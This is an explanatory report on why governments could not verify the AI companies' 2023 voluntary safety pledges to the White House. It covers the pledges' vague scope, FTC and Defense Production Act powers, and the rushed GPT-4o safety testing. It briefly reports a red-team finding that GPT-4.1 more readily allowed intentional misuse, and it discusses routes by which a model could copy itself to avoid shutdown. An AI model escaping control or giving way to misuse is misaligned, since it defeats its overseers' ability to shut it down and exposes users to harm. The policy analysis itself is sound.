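# Why governments could not verify voluntary AI safety pledges

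## What did the companies promise, and what would checking it take?

In July 2023 seven American technology companies made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop artificial intelligence. Eight more companies made the same promises that September, in slightly different wording, and Apple joined them in July 2024. These promises, the 2023 commitments, cover safety testing, security and openness with the public. They mainly concern generative AI, which produces text, images or audio on request. No law required companies to sign, and no official or agency was given the job of checking whether they kept their promises, or the right to check.

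The first seven signatories were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and three younger firms, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Inflection (which makes the chatbot Pi). In September the White House added a more mixed group of Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Cohere and Stability AI train their own models, but Nvidia chiefly designs chips and Scale AI chiefly supplies training data. Apple signed after the launch of its Apple Intelligence product, and the White House announced the signature on 26 July 2024 (White House, 2024). The mix matters for checking because some pledges fit some signatories badly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, give the example of companies that pledged tighter security around models but largely do not develop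 any.

### The eight pledges

The White House's July document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups the pledges under safety, security and trust. Each pledge has a short title and a paragraph of detail, and the detail often commits a company to less than the title suggests.

1. The companies promised to red-team their models. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously, or to find dangerous abilities in it, before others do. They would use both their own staff and independent experts for all major public releases, and look in particular at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber attacks, the control of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias.
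2. They promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The firm part of this pledge is to set up or join a forum that develops common standards.
3. They promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model. Only staff whose job requires it would have access, and each company would run a programme to detect threats from insiders.
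4. They promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to a bug bounty programme they already ran.
5. They promised to mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark or a record of origin, and to build tools for checking whether a given item came from their own systems.
6. They promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests. Developers usually call such a report a system card or model card.
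7. They promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, to advance research on safety and privacy, and to protect children.
8. They promised to support the use of advanced AI on problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and to support training for students and workers.

Some of the pledges' limits are easy to miss. Under the second, the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new dangers, so a company could join, share nothing, and still argue that it had kept its word. The third ties insider-threat detection to the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards those secrets carelessly has to do little to comply. Under the sixth, companies publish results on dangerous abilities only as far as is responsible, and each company decides how far that is.

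A larger gap is that nothing in the pledges ties red-teaming results to the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The White House wrote in its preamble that companies have a duty to establish that a product is safe before the public gets it, but none of the eight pledges makes this a condition of release. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway, and still have met the literal terms of the first pledge.

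### What "voluntary" meant

Neither version of the text contains a date for reporting back, a named body to check compliance, a right for anyone to inspect a company, or a penalty. Reporters noticed these gaps on the day of the announcement. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), noted that some pledges called for outside oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the companies or hold them to account. NPR's report, carried as Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), found only one concrete example of outside testing, an event at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas the following month where some of the companies, including Google and OpenAI, would open their systems to testing. It was unclear who would do such testing afterwards or who would choose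 the testers.

The administration acknowledged this. In the July document, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and added that this would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. In September it described them as a "bridge to government action". Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, but also that it needed legislation. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think-tank, similarly considered them a valuable first step, provided that binding regulation followed, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (CNAS, 2023).

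There was a reasonable case for starting with voluntary measures. They let companies try different methods, as Wang and colleagues point out, and countries with different legal systems can adopt them. They are also quick, and Zients said the government had learned from social media that it had to move fast, according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). The plan's weakness was that it depended on Congress to take a second step.

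### Which models the pledges cover

Five of the eight pledges (red-teaming, weight security, bounties, marking and public reporting) apply only to models "in scope", and the two versions of the text define that term differently.

In July 2023 the companies limited the pledges to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The frontier is the highest level of general capability any developer has reached so far, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. The pledges listed the models that a new one had to surpass: OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. None of the listed models was itself covered. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* changed the test to whether a model was "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company".

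The two tests are nearly equivalent for a company in the lead, but they can give opposite answers for a company behind it, as Inflection's case shows. Inflection signed the July version. Four months later, in Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), it announced a model that it called the second most capable language model in the world. The model was well ahead of Inflection-1, the company's previous best, but behind GPT-4. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Inflection-2 scored 89.0 and GPT-4 scored 95.3, though the company warned that the two figures were not directly comparable.

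Inflection-2 is in scope under the September test, because it beat the company's own best model, but not under the July test that Inflection had signed, because GPT-4 was already better. So the company had no duty under the commitments to red-team Inflection-2, protect its unreleased weights or publish a report on it. It may have done all of these things anyway. Inflection AI mentioned the White House commitments in the announcement and described its safety evaluations as rigorous.

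The word "current" causes a further difficulty. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays where GPT-4 stood, and every later model that passes that mark is covered, whoever makes it. If it refers to the day of each release, only a model that beats every rival on the market counts, and a company that always trails the leader could go on releasing models for years without one of them coming into scope. Nothing in the text settles which reading is right. (Inflection-2 falls outside on both.)

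There is also no measure of "overall more powerful", and a model can easily be better at one thing and worse at another. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said the model outperformed some of its existing ones on certain tests, especially in programming, but it published no system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch, in a report excerpted by AllSides (2025), that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". OpenAI did not cite the 2023 text, so this does not prove how it read the scope clause. But it shows a developer deciding for itself which of its models are frontier models, and the clause works the same way in practice when nobody else is responsible for deciding.

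The September text is broader but looser in places. Companies would cover the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both red-teaming and information sharing became subject to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. The exception for contractual obligations is odd, since a company helps write its own contracts and can agree to confidentiality terms that limit what it may later share. The White House did not say in its announcement which version Apple had signed.

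### How long the pledges last

Both versions contain the same sentence on duration. The companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. Neither version sets an end date or provides for a change of government.

That second point mattered in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI but, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the companies' commitments. In March 2025 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 pledges from its website. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, replied that this was not a substantive change and that Anthropic still followed the pledges, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

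It is harder to say whether the commitments are still in force. Federal legislation has not replaced them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress remained at an impasse in September 2026, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House that month is itself voluntary. The effect of state law is less clear. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The framework covers testing for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents, all subjects that overlap with several of the pledges. The drafters did not say whether a state's rules would count, how much overlap makes the issues "substantially the same", or whether one pledge could lapse while the others continued. The most natural reading is that the commitments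 still stand, at least where no law has taken their place, but a company would have some grounds to argue the opposite.

### What a checker would need

Verification means using evidence a company does not control to establish whether it did what it promised. This requires a standard precise enough to give a yes or a no, access to the evidence, and the skill to judge it. Enforcement means imposing a consequence on a company that has broken a promise or rule, and it also requires all three.

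Wang and colleagues found that the text of the pledges lacks "decidable criteria" for whether a company has done enough. To score the companies (the average was 53 per cent), they had to break the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and write their own criteria for each. Two of the researchers then separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about three-quarters, and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. If two people on the same project, using the same documents, disagree about one answer in four, a company and a regulator with opposed interests would surely disagree about more.

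Better drafting would not solve the separate problem of access. Only the sixth pledge committed the companies to publishing information, in reports that would also summarize their red-teaming procedures. They could keep most of the other pledges in full without showing the public anything. Some of that secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government or a competitor. In such cases a checker needs an audit right, which is a legal or contractual right to inspect records, systems or staff without asking the company's permission each time. An auditor can read an access log in confidence, and a system card is not a substitute because the company chooses what goes into it.

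Skill is the requirement outsiders most easily forget. To judge a red-teaming report on biological weapons, a reader has to know enough biology to see which questions the testers failed to ask, and enough about language models to know whether a more persistent user would have got an answer. Zients seems to have understood this, since he told Axios that legislation was necessary both to bring the experts into government and to give it the authority to hold companies accountable.

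The table applies these requirements to four of the pledges.

| Pledge | How precise is the standard? | Who holds the evidence? | What skill does judging it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Low: no minimum effort and no pass mark | The company; outside testers know their own part | Model testing, plus biology, chemistry or cyber security |
| Weight security | Low: the company's own trade-secret protection is the yardstick | The company alone | Security auditing and insider-threat detection |
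| Information sharing | High for joining a forum, very low for sharing anything in it | The company, and whoever received the information | Enough technical knowledge to recognise what is missing |
| Bug bounties | Fairly high: a programme exists and includes AI systems, or it does not | Anyone, for the programme's existence; the company and those who reported flaws, for its results | Little for its existence, security expertise for its quality |

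A member of the public with a web browser can check much of the bounty pledge. Weight security is the hardest pledge to check, because outsiders take no part in it and so have no record of it. Under the information-sharing pledge, a government may be one of the recipients. Its officials then know what a company has told them, but they would have to see inside the company to learn what it has held back.

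None of the four sets a consequence for a breach. An official who had somehow proved one could have made it public and let customers judge the company. Zients' "every lever" suggests the White House had something stronger in mind, but neither NPR nor Axios reported which levers he meant.

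## What legal powers and testing capacity could governments have used?

When Zients promised to use "every lever", the federal government already had several ways to make an AI company hand over documents and answer questions, but it had hardly anyone who could judge the answers. The government did not check the 2023 commitments partly because it was unable to and partly because it did not try, and the second reason became more important as time passed after July 2023.

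### Testing capacity in July 2023

Neither the US nor the UK had an established public body for testing frontier models when the first seven companies signed. Four months later, each government announced an AI safety institute, a body that studies and tests advanced AI. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, listed the US administration's other work on AI. The only item with a dollar figure was $140 million for seven research institutes.

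Even with the experts Zients had asked for, a government tester would first have had to decide what to test because, as WilmerHale pointed out, the red-teaming pledge specifies no common tests or benchmarks.

The shortage of testers eased fairly quickly. By November 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the British and American institutes were working with them to test new models before launch, under access agreements the companies had accepted, according to Miller (2024) in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* Some questions didn't require technical testing, such as whether outside experts had red-teamed a model before its release or which employees could copy its weights. An ordinary investigator could learn much of the answer to both from contracts, emails and access logs, provided that someone had the power to demand them.

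### What the Federal Trade Commission could demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent federal agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, had that power. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (2025) defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A company's promise can be deceptive even if no law required the company to make it.

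The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quickly warned, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, that the FTC could use Section 5 against a signatory that broke its pledges. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary from four days after the signing, went further and argued that the agency could enforce the pledges as they stood. The best precedents were Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes governing the transfer of Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with them. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had also published the AI pledges on their own websites, which makes it harder to treat the pledges as a private understanding with the White House. The commentary added that the states have almost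 identical powers and predicted that the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce the pledges, but no such case has become public.

The FTC can investigate a company by issuing a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the FTC can require the company to produce documents, answer questions in writing and give oral testimony before any formal proceedings begin. The company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the commission needs a court order to enforce it. This power comes close to an audit right over records and staff, but it does not extend to testing the company's models, which the statute does not list.

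OpenAI had already received a civil investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 13 July 2023, eight days before the White House announcement, the Washington Post published a leaked copy. The demand asked whether the company had engaged in "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" or had deceived consumers about risks of harm, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). Some of the questions came close to the subjects of the pledges. The FTC asked how OpenAI assessed risk and safety before it released a new language model, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). It also asked about security incidents, and about complaints involving the dangers in the GPT-4 system card, which include weapons proliferation and cyber attacks. The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought the answers could support a case if they contradicted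 OpenAI's public statements (*Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*).

The FTC cannot have written that demand to check OpenAI's pledges, because OpenAI had not yet made them in public. But it could have sent another demand later. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Trade Commission* (2023) reports that in November 2023 the commissioners approved a resolution that made it easier for staff to issue demands in AI investigations. It is unknown whether anyone then used the resolution to ask about the pledges. FTC investigations are normally secret, and ArentFox Schiff noted that outsiders rarely hear of one before the agency sues or closes the file. The lack of any publicly known inquiry into the pledges is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that there was none.

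The third power would have suited the pledges best. The U.S. Code's *Additional powers of Commission* allows the FTC to investigate a company's conduct and practices and to order it to file special reports. Lawyers call these demands 6(b) orders, after the subsection. The FTC can use them to study an industry generally, without a suspect or a specific enforcement purpose, and can publish parts of what it learns when that serves the public interest. A company that ignores an order can owe a penalty for each day of delay.

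In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave them 45 days to reply. Google and the other four had signed the 2023 commitments six months earlier. But the study was about competition. The FTC asked about the terms of the big cloud companies' investments in AI developers, about market share, and about how the partnerships affected decisions on new product releases. Its list of topics did not include red-teaming, model weights or any other subject of the pledges.

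A later study gives a good idea of what it could have asked. In September 2025 the FTC wrote to seven firms about chatbots that act as companions, and Swift and Miller (2025), in *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*, name Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI among them. The FTC wanted to learn what the companies had done to evaluate safety and protect children and teenagers. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required each company to describe how it had red-teamed any model of its own that it used in these products. For each version of a product, the company had to give:

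- the release date
- the main measures and thresholds it used to decide whether the version was ready
- the safeguards it considered, and its reasons for rejecting any of them
- the job title of whoever approved the release

The company also had to produce supporting documents, and an official had to swear to the report. Much of this would have served as a questionnaire on the first pledge if "AI companion" were changed to "model in scope". A sworn answer alone is not verification, because it comes from the company. But an official who swears to something false takes a personal risk that publishing a blog post doesn't carry, and internal documents written before anyone expected an inquiry are much better evidence than a system card.

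### Why a deception case would have been hard

The FTC could have questioned companies more easily than it could have won a deception case against them. To prove deception, it would have needed a promise specific enough to break, but the pledges are full of vague phrases such as "work toward" and "prioritize".

The agency's successful AI cases have been about more specific claims. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Moves to Expand AI Deployment Oversight with 'Operation AI Comply'* (2024) describes a group of actions the agency announced in September 2024 against deceptive or unfair uses of AI. The FTC also pursued DoNotPay, which it alleged had misrepresented its AI system as equivalent to a human lawyer, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2024), a research group in Washington. An investigator can test a claim like that by giving the product some legal work, but has no similar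 way to test a company's claim that it red-teamed a model thoroughly enough, because the pledge sets no minimum.

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* argued that the FTC could deal with vague pledges by judging the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so small print would not necessarily protect a company. It also said two pledges were already definite enough to act on, those to carry out internal and external testing and to report publicly on a system's abilities and limits. That seems right for extreme cases. A company that promised outside testing at the White House and then used no outside testers on a major release would have had little defence, but hiring two outside experts for a week would have given it a much stronger one.

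The consumer test is also hard to apply to some safety pledges, because a false statement has to be material, which roughly means that it matters to people deciding what to buy or use. A parent might well choose a chatbot because its maker promised to test it. It is much harder to imagine a customer choosing one because of how the company guards its model weights, although theft of the weights could do far more damage. The commentary also conceded that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have not often had to rule on such arguments.

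Investigators can check a company's claim to belong to a data-transfer programme against the programme's own records. No such outside records exist for the security of model weights, so an agency would need a tip or a leak before it knew which company to investigate.

This problem is more practical than legal, because the FTC can demand information on weaker grounds than it needs to issue a complaint. A complaint requires reason to believe that someone is breaking or has broken the law. An investigative demand requires only reason to believe that someone may have material relevant to a possible violation. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, confused the two thresholds in a September 2023 letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan. He described the lower one more or less correctly, but then asked whether the agency had evidence that OpenAI had violated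 Section 5 before it sent its demand, which the statute does not require. The letter does show that such demands can draw political attacks. Cruz accused the FTC of "fearmongering" and of pursuing theories beyond its legal authority, and he demanded documents on how the agency had approved the demand to OpenAI. An agency considering a second round of questions, about promises the companies had made voluntarily, could expect similar attacks.

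Outside groups tried to get the FTC to act. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, or CAIDP (2023), first complained to the commission about OpenAI in March 2023. That November it filed a 37-page supplement that, among other things, drew attention to the company's "failure to uphold commitments". CAIDP's public summary of the supplement does not identify the commitments. The group also told the commission that it had not received even an acknowledgement of its complaint.

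EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 29 October 2024, is more detailed but further from the pledges. It mainly concerns personal data that OpenAI collected from the web, privacy, and false or biased output. It takes its standards from documents other than the 2023 commitments, including international AI principles and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, because the FTC may consider established public policy, along with other evidence, when it decides whether a practice is unfair. President Trump revoked the order less than three months after the filing, which weakened that part of the argument. Miller's article describes the complaint, more loosely than EPIC's text supports, as being about OpenAI's "reporting commitments" under the order.

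EPIC criticised OpenAI's safety framework for concentrating on cyber attacks, weapons and model autonomy, the kinds of risk that the red-teaming pledge puts first. It called these "far-flung existential risks" and said the framework neglected the errors and bias that consumers already face. So even if the FTC had granted everything EPIC asked for, it might have learned little about tests for dangerous abilities. But EPIC also wanted the FTC to make OpenAI obtain regular audits of its models from an independent professional. Such an order would have mattered a great deal, because it would have created the audit right that the White House never asked for.

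The complaint also includes a good example of a workable deception claim. OpenAI said on a help page that ChatGPT "does not copy or store training information in a database". EPIC challenged this by citing an experiment in which outside researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce large amounts of its training data. OpenAI might dispute what that proves about storage, but the claim rests on a specific statement and on evidence that outsiders obtained without the company's help. A claim based on the weight security pledge would have neither. No FTC action on the complaint is publicly known.

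### The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

The Biden administration's most serious attempt to get information from inside the companies used a different legal route, the Defense Production Act. The Act gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and the Commerce Department can use it to survey companies and require them to answer. On 30 October 2023, Biden set out a broad policy on AI in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (Inside Government Contracts, 2024) explains that part of the order told Commerce to use the Act to collect information from the developers of the most advanced models.

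The Commerce Department began with a pilot survey. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, announced in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Developers would report on their development work, cybersecurity measures and red-teaming results, according to Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession*. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* adds that the reports would be quarterly and cover plans for the following six months, and that officials would send follow-up questions. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* notes that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties.

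Unlike the pledges, the proposed rule had a measurable threshold. It would have applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The number of operations is a crude measure of a model's capability, but an engineer can calculate it from training records.

The reports would have covered much of the substance of the red-teaming and weight-security pledges without quite enforcing either. Companies would have had to report the results of red-teaming but not to do any particular amount of it, and officials would still have started from the company's own account. But officials could have compared answers across quarters and companies and asked about anything odd, with the power to seek penalties if needed. This would have been a large step for a government that had been relying on system cards.

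The rule came too late, because it was still only a proposal in September 2024 and a new president revoked the executive order behind it four months later. Congress could have put the same duty into a statute, which the president could not have revoked.

### Letters, hearings and subpoenas

Members of Congress can write to a company and ask whether it has kept its promises. The company does not have to reply, and if it does, it decides what to include. Senator Mark Warner, for example, published AI companies' responses on what they were doing about malicious use, but the information in them was self-reported.

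Hearings can bring in people the companies do not control. In September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four former insiders. Harris (2024), who had worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams until 2023, said in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* that those teams no longer existed. He called the 2023 commitments "positive steps. But not enough." Miller reports that William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, told the senators that companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing and that there was a "real risk" they would miss dangerous abilities in future systems.

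This testimony is relevant to the pledges but doesn't settle whether any company broke one. Meta had promised "generally" to empower its trust and safety teams. Closing two of them looks bad, but Meta could have moved their work elsewhere, and Harris was no longer there to see whether it had. Saunders was warning about the future. To find out more, the senators would have needed internal documents. Congressional committees can subpoena records and witnesses, and anyone who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt. No committee has publicly disclosed subpoenaing a signatory over its 2023 pledges. The subcommittee was focused on new legislation, which Harris had come to request.

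### What officials relied on instead

The White House's public statements on compliance rested mostly on trust. In July 2024, a year after the pledge, members of OpenAI's safety staff told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. White House spokeswoman Robyn Patterson responded that companies had made commitments on independent testing and transparency which the president "expects they will meet", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024). Her statement was about what companies would do in future, and she did not say that anyone in government had asked OpenAI what it had tested.

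Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, was more definite that September, saying that publishing a model card with each major new system was something companies had "committed to and have lived up to". This was reasonable evidence of compliance with the sixth pledge, to publish reports, because anyone can check whether a card exists. The cards are very weak evidence of compliance with the other seven, since each company writes its own. Even compliance with the sixth pledge depended on the companies' continuing goodwill, as OpenAI showed the following April when it released GPT-4.1 without a card.

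All the original signatories except Inflection gave Miller details of what they had done, such as red-teaming exercises, bug bounties and watermarks. Inflection's chief executive sent a general statement. Miller noticed that none of the companies' updates contained the word "audit".

### Unable or unwilling?

Officials gave two main arguments for this approach. The first was that the government had to move quickly and not "chase this technology", as Zients put it. The second, in Miller's paraphrase of Buchanan, was that the agreements were a much-needed source of information about the industry.

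The need to act quickly was a good reason to ask for voluntary promises in July 2023, since Congress had passed nothing and the alternative that summer was probably no commitments at all. It does less to justify not checking the promises afterwards. The FTC gave five companies 45 days to answer questions about their cloud partnerships, and it could have asked about red-teaming at the same time.

The second argument also has some merit. Officials learned things from the companies that they would not otherwise have known, and they had reason to fear losing that source of information. If the government had used the first voluntary promises to prosecute companies, the companies would surely have made their next promises vaguer. But a 6(b) study would have carried less of that risk than a lawsuit, because it does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. It would also have given officials more information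 than the companies chose to volunteer.

The White House could not order the FTC to act. The executive order could only encourage the agency to consider using its existing powers "as it deems appropriate" to protect competition, consumers and workers. The administration could use the Defense Production Act itself, and it chose to use it to build a new reporting system for future models, leaving the existing promises unchecked in the meantime.

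More recent events make it less likely that a lack of capacity was the whole explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which alarmed officials who had previously shown little interest in AI safety rules. President Trump signed an order on testing new models that June, when the United States had had its own testing institute for more than two years. The order still relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and rules out any reading that would authorise "mandatory governmental licensing", according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The government had again decided not to make testing compulsory, even though it had testers and a new reason to worry. Trump's views on regulation differ from Biden's, so this does not prove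 anything about what Biden's officials wanted.

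## Could governments tell whether models were properly red-teamed?

In most cases, governments could not tell. Officials could read what companies published about their red-teaming, and from late 2023 some could test models themselves. Neither gave them the records they needed to judge whether a company had tested as promised.

The first pledge called for internal and outside testing of every major release in scope, "significant attention" to five areas of risk, and published red-teaming procedures. But the White House text asked companies to attend to the five areas "in designing the regime", meaning their overall system of testing. A company could therefore argue that it had considered a danger carefully and decided that a light test, or no test, was enough.

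To judge that argument, an inspector would need at least these records:

- The test plan, written before testing began. Without it, nobody can tell whether the company dropped a test that was going badly.
- The dates on which the final model was ready, the tests started and finished, and managers fixed the launch.
- The raw results, including the prompts and the model's answers. A summary such as "low risk" depends on someone's judgement of the borderline answers.
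- The exact version of the model that the testers used. Developers often keep changing a model until its release, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warns that small changes can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features.
- The release decision: who made it, which results they had seen, and whether anyone objected.

A system card may summarise some of this, but the company keeps the rest private. The public has come closest to seeing inside such a process with GPT-4o, and only because employees talked to a newspaper.

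### The GPT-4o launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The model was the first big test of the company's preparedness framework, its own procedure for checking whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI defined a catastrophe as an event that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people.

Two months later, the Washington Post published an account of that week of testing. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new procedure because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The employees had expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated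 the procedure as an afterthought.

A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the evaluations had taken place within a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said that a week had been enough to complete them. He had realised in April that time would be short, and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

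The team also held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal board that reviews test results and advises the leadership, to expect limited time for its review. The representative said of the arrangement, "This (was) just not the best way to do it."

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had carried out "extensive internal and external" tests to comply with the White House commitments, had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. One delayed feature was the voice function, which many users had expected at launch but OpenAI postponed to the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly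 "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

The Post also cited two former employees, whose remarks are weaker evidence about this launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a different safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, before the week in question.

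### Was it a breach?

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a week was enough, and the pledge sets no standard for deciding. The length of testing alone wouldn't settle the question, because dozens of well-prepared evaluators could accomplish more in a week than two could in a month.

The party is weak evidence, though it looks bad, because companies routinely plan launches before they finish testing, and they can cancel a party. The fallback plan is more revealing. It let the team act on a bad result, which is more than the pledges required, since they didn't make release depend on the tests. But it also suggests that the leaders had decided OpenAI would launch something in May, and had left open only which version.

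The employees were complaining about OpenAI's own framework, which is a separate document from the 2023 commitments. The framework called for outside auditors if the risks were high enough, while the pledge called for independent experts on every major release in scope, so OpenAI could have neglected one and complied with the other. None of the three people was reported as saying that the company used no outside testers or ignored one of the five risk areas, either of which would have been a much clearer breach. Held's statement did not identify the external testers or describe what they did.

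An inspector could have made progress quickly by checking the Safety Advisory Group's records. If the group received its scorecard of risks after the leaders had committed to the final version, the review was a formality. If it had two full days and asked for changes, OpenAI's defence would look fairly good. The Post did not report how long the group had. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that "we have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

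Even this much became public only because people were willing to risk their jobs. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public despite confidentiality agreements.

### Did Microsoft and Meta test for self-replication?

Self-replication is a model's ability to copy itself, which could make it hard to shut down. The pledge names it, so whether a company tests for it should be easier to check than the general quality of the company's testing. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it.

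A Meta spokesperson confirmed part of this, saying that the company did not specifically test for self-replication but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. Transformer's article includes no reply from Microsoft, so the claim about Microsoft rests on the lack of any public sign of such tests.

Meta's answer is partly reasonable, because a model that cannot break into a badly defended computer is unlikely to copy itself onto one against the owner's wishes. But a model could also copy itself by renting a server, which takes money and some administrative skill but no hacking. Meta also let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so a Llama model would not have had to steal its own weights. A cyber test could miss both of these routes. Still, Meta had promised "significant attention" to the capacity for self-replication without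 specifying a test. It could argue that the cyber assessments met that promise, though a critic could reasonably reply that they examined only a precursor to self-replication.

A reporter learned more about the companies' red-teaming by asking one question than readers could learn from the published documents. Any official could have asked every signatory the same question and requested the test reports. Without those reports, as Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer, outsiders did not know the results of the red-teaming or exactly what the companies were testing for.

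### Releases without a timely report

Companies sometimes release a model without a published report, which is the natural place to look for such details. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It told TechCrunch only that the model was not a frontier model, but it gave a fuller justification in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. A spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's revised preparedness framework, which focuses on "severe" harms, and to a 2023 blog post about testing models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The July 2023 scope clause uses those exact words, so OpenAI seems to have relied on that clause, or at least its language, nearly two years later.

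SplxAI, a company that sells AI red-teaming, tested GPT-4.1 by setting up a chatbot as a financial adviser with 11 security rules and running more than 1,000 simulated cases. Its researchers used the instructions they had earlier written for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI had said the new model needed more explicit instructions, and the researchers did get better results when they wrote new ones from scratch, which took four to five hours.

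SplxAI's results were useful for businesses thinking of switching models, but they are poor evidence about whether OpenAI kept its pledge. They would look the same whether OpenAI had run similar tests, seen the same weakness and released the model anyway, or had run no such tests. A financial chatbot that wanders off topic also has little to do with weapons or self-replication.

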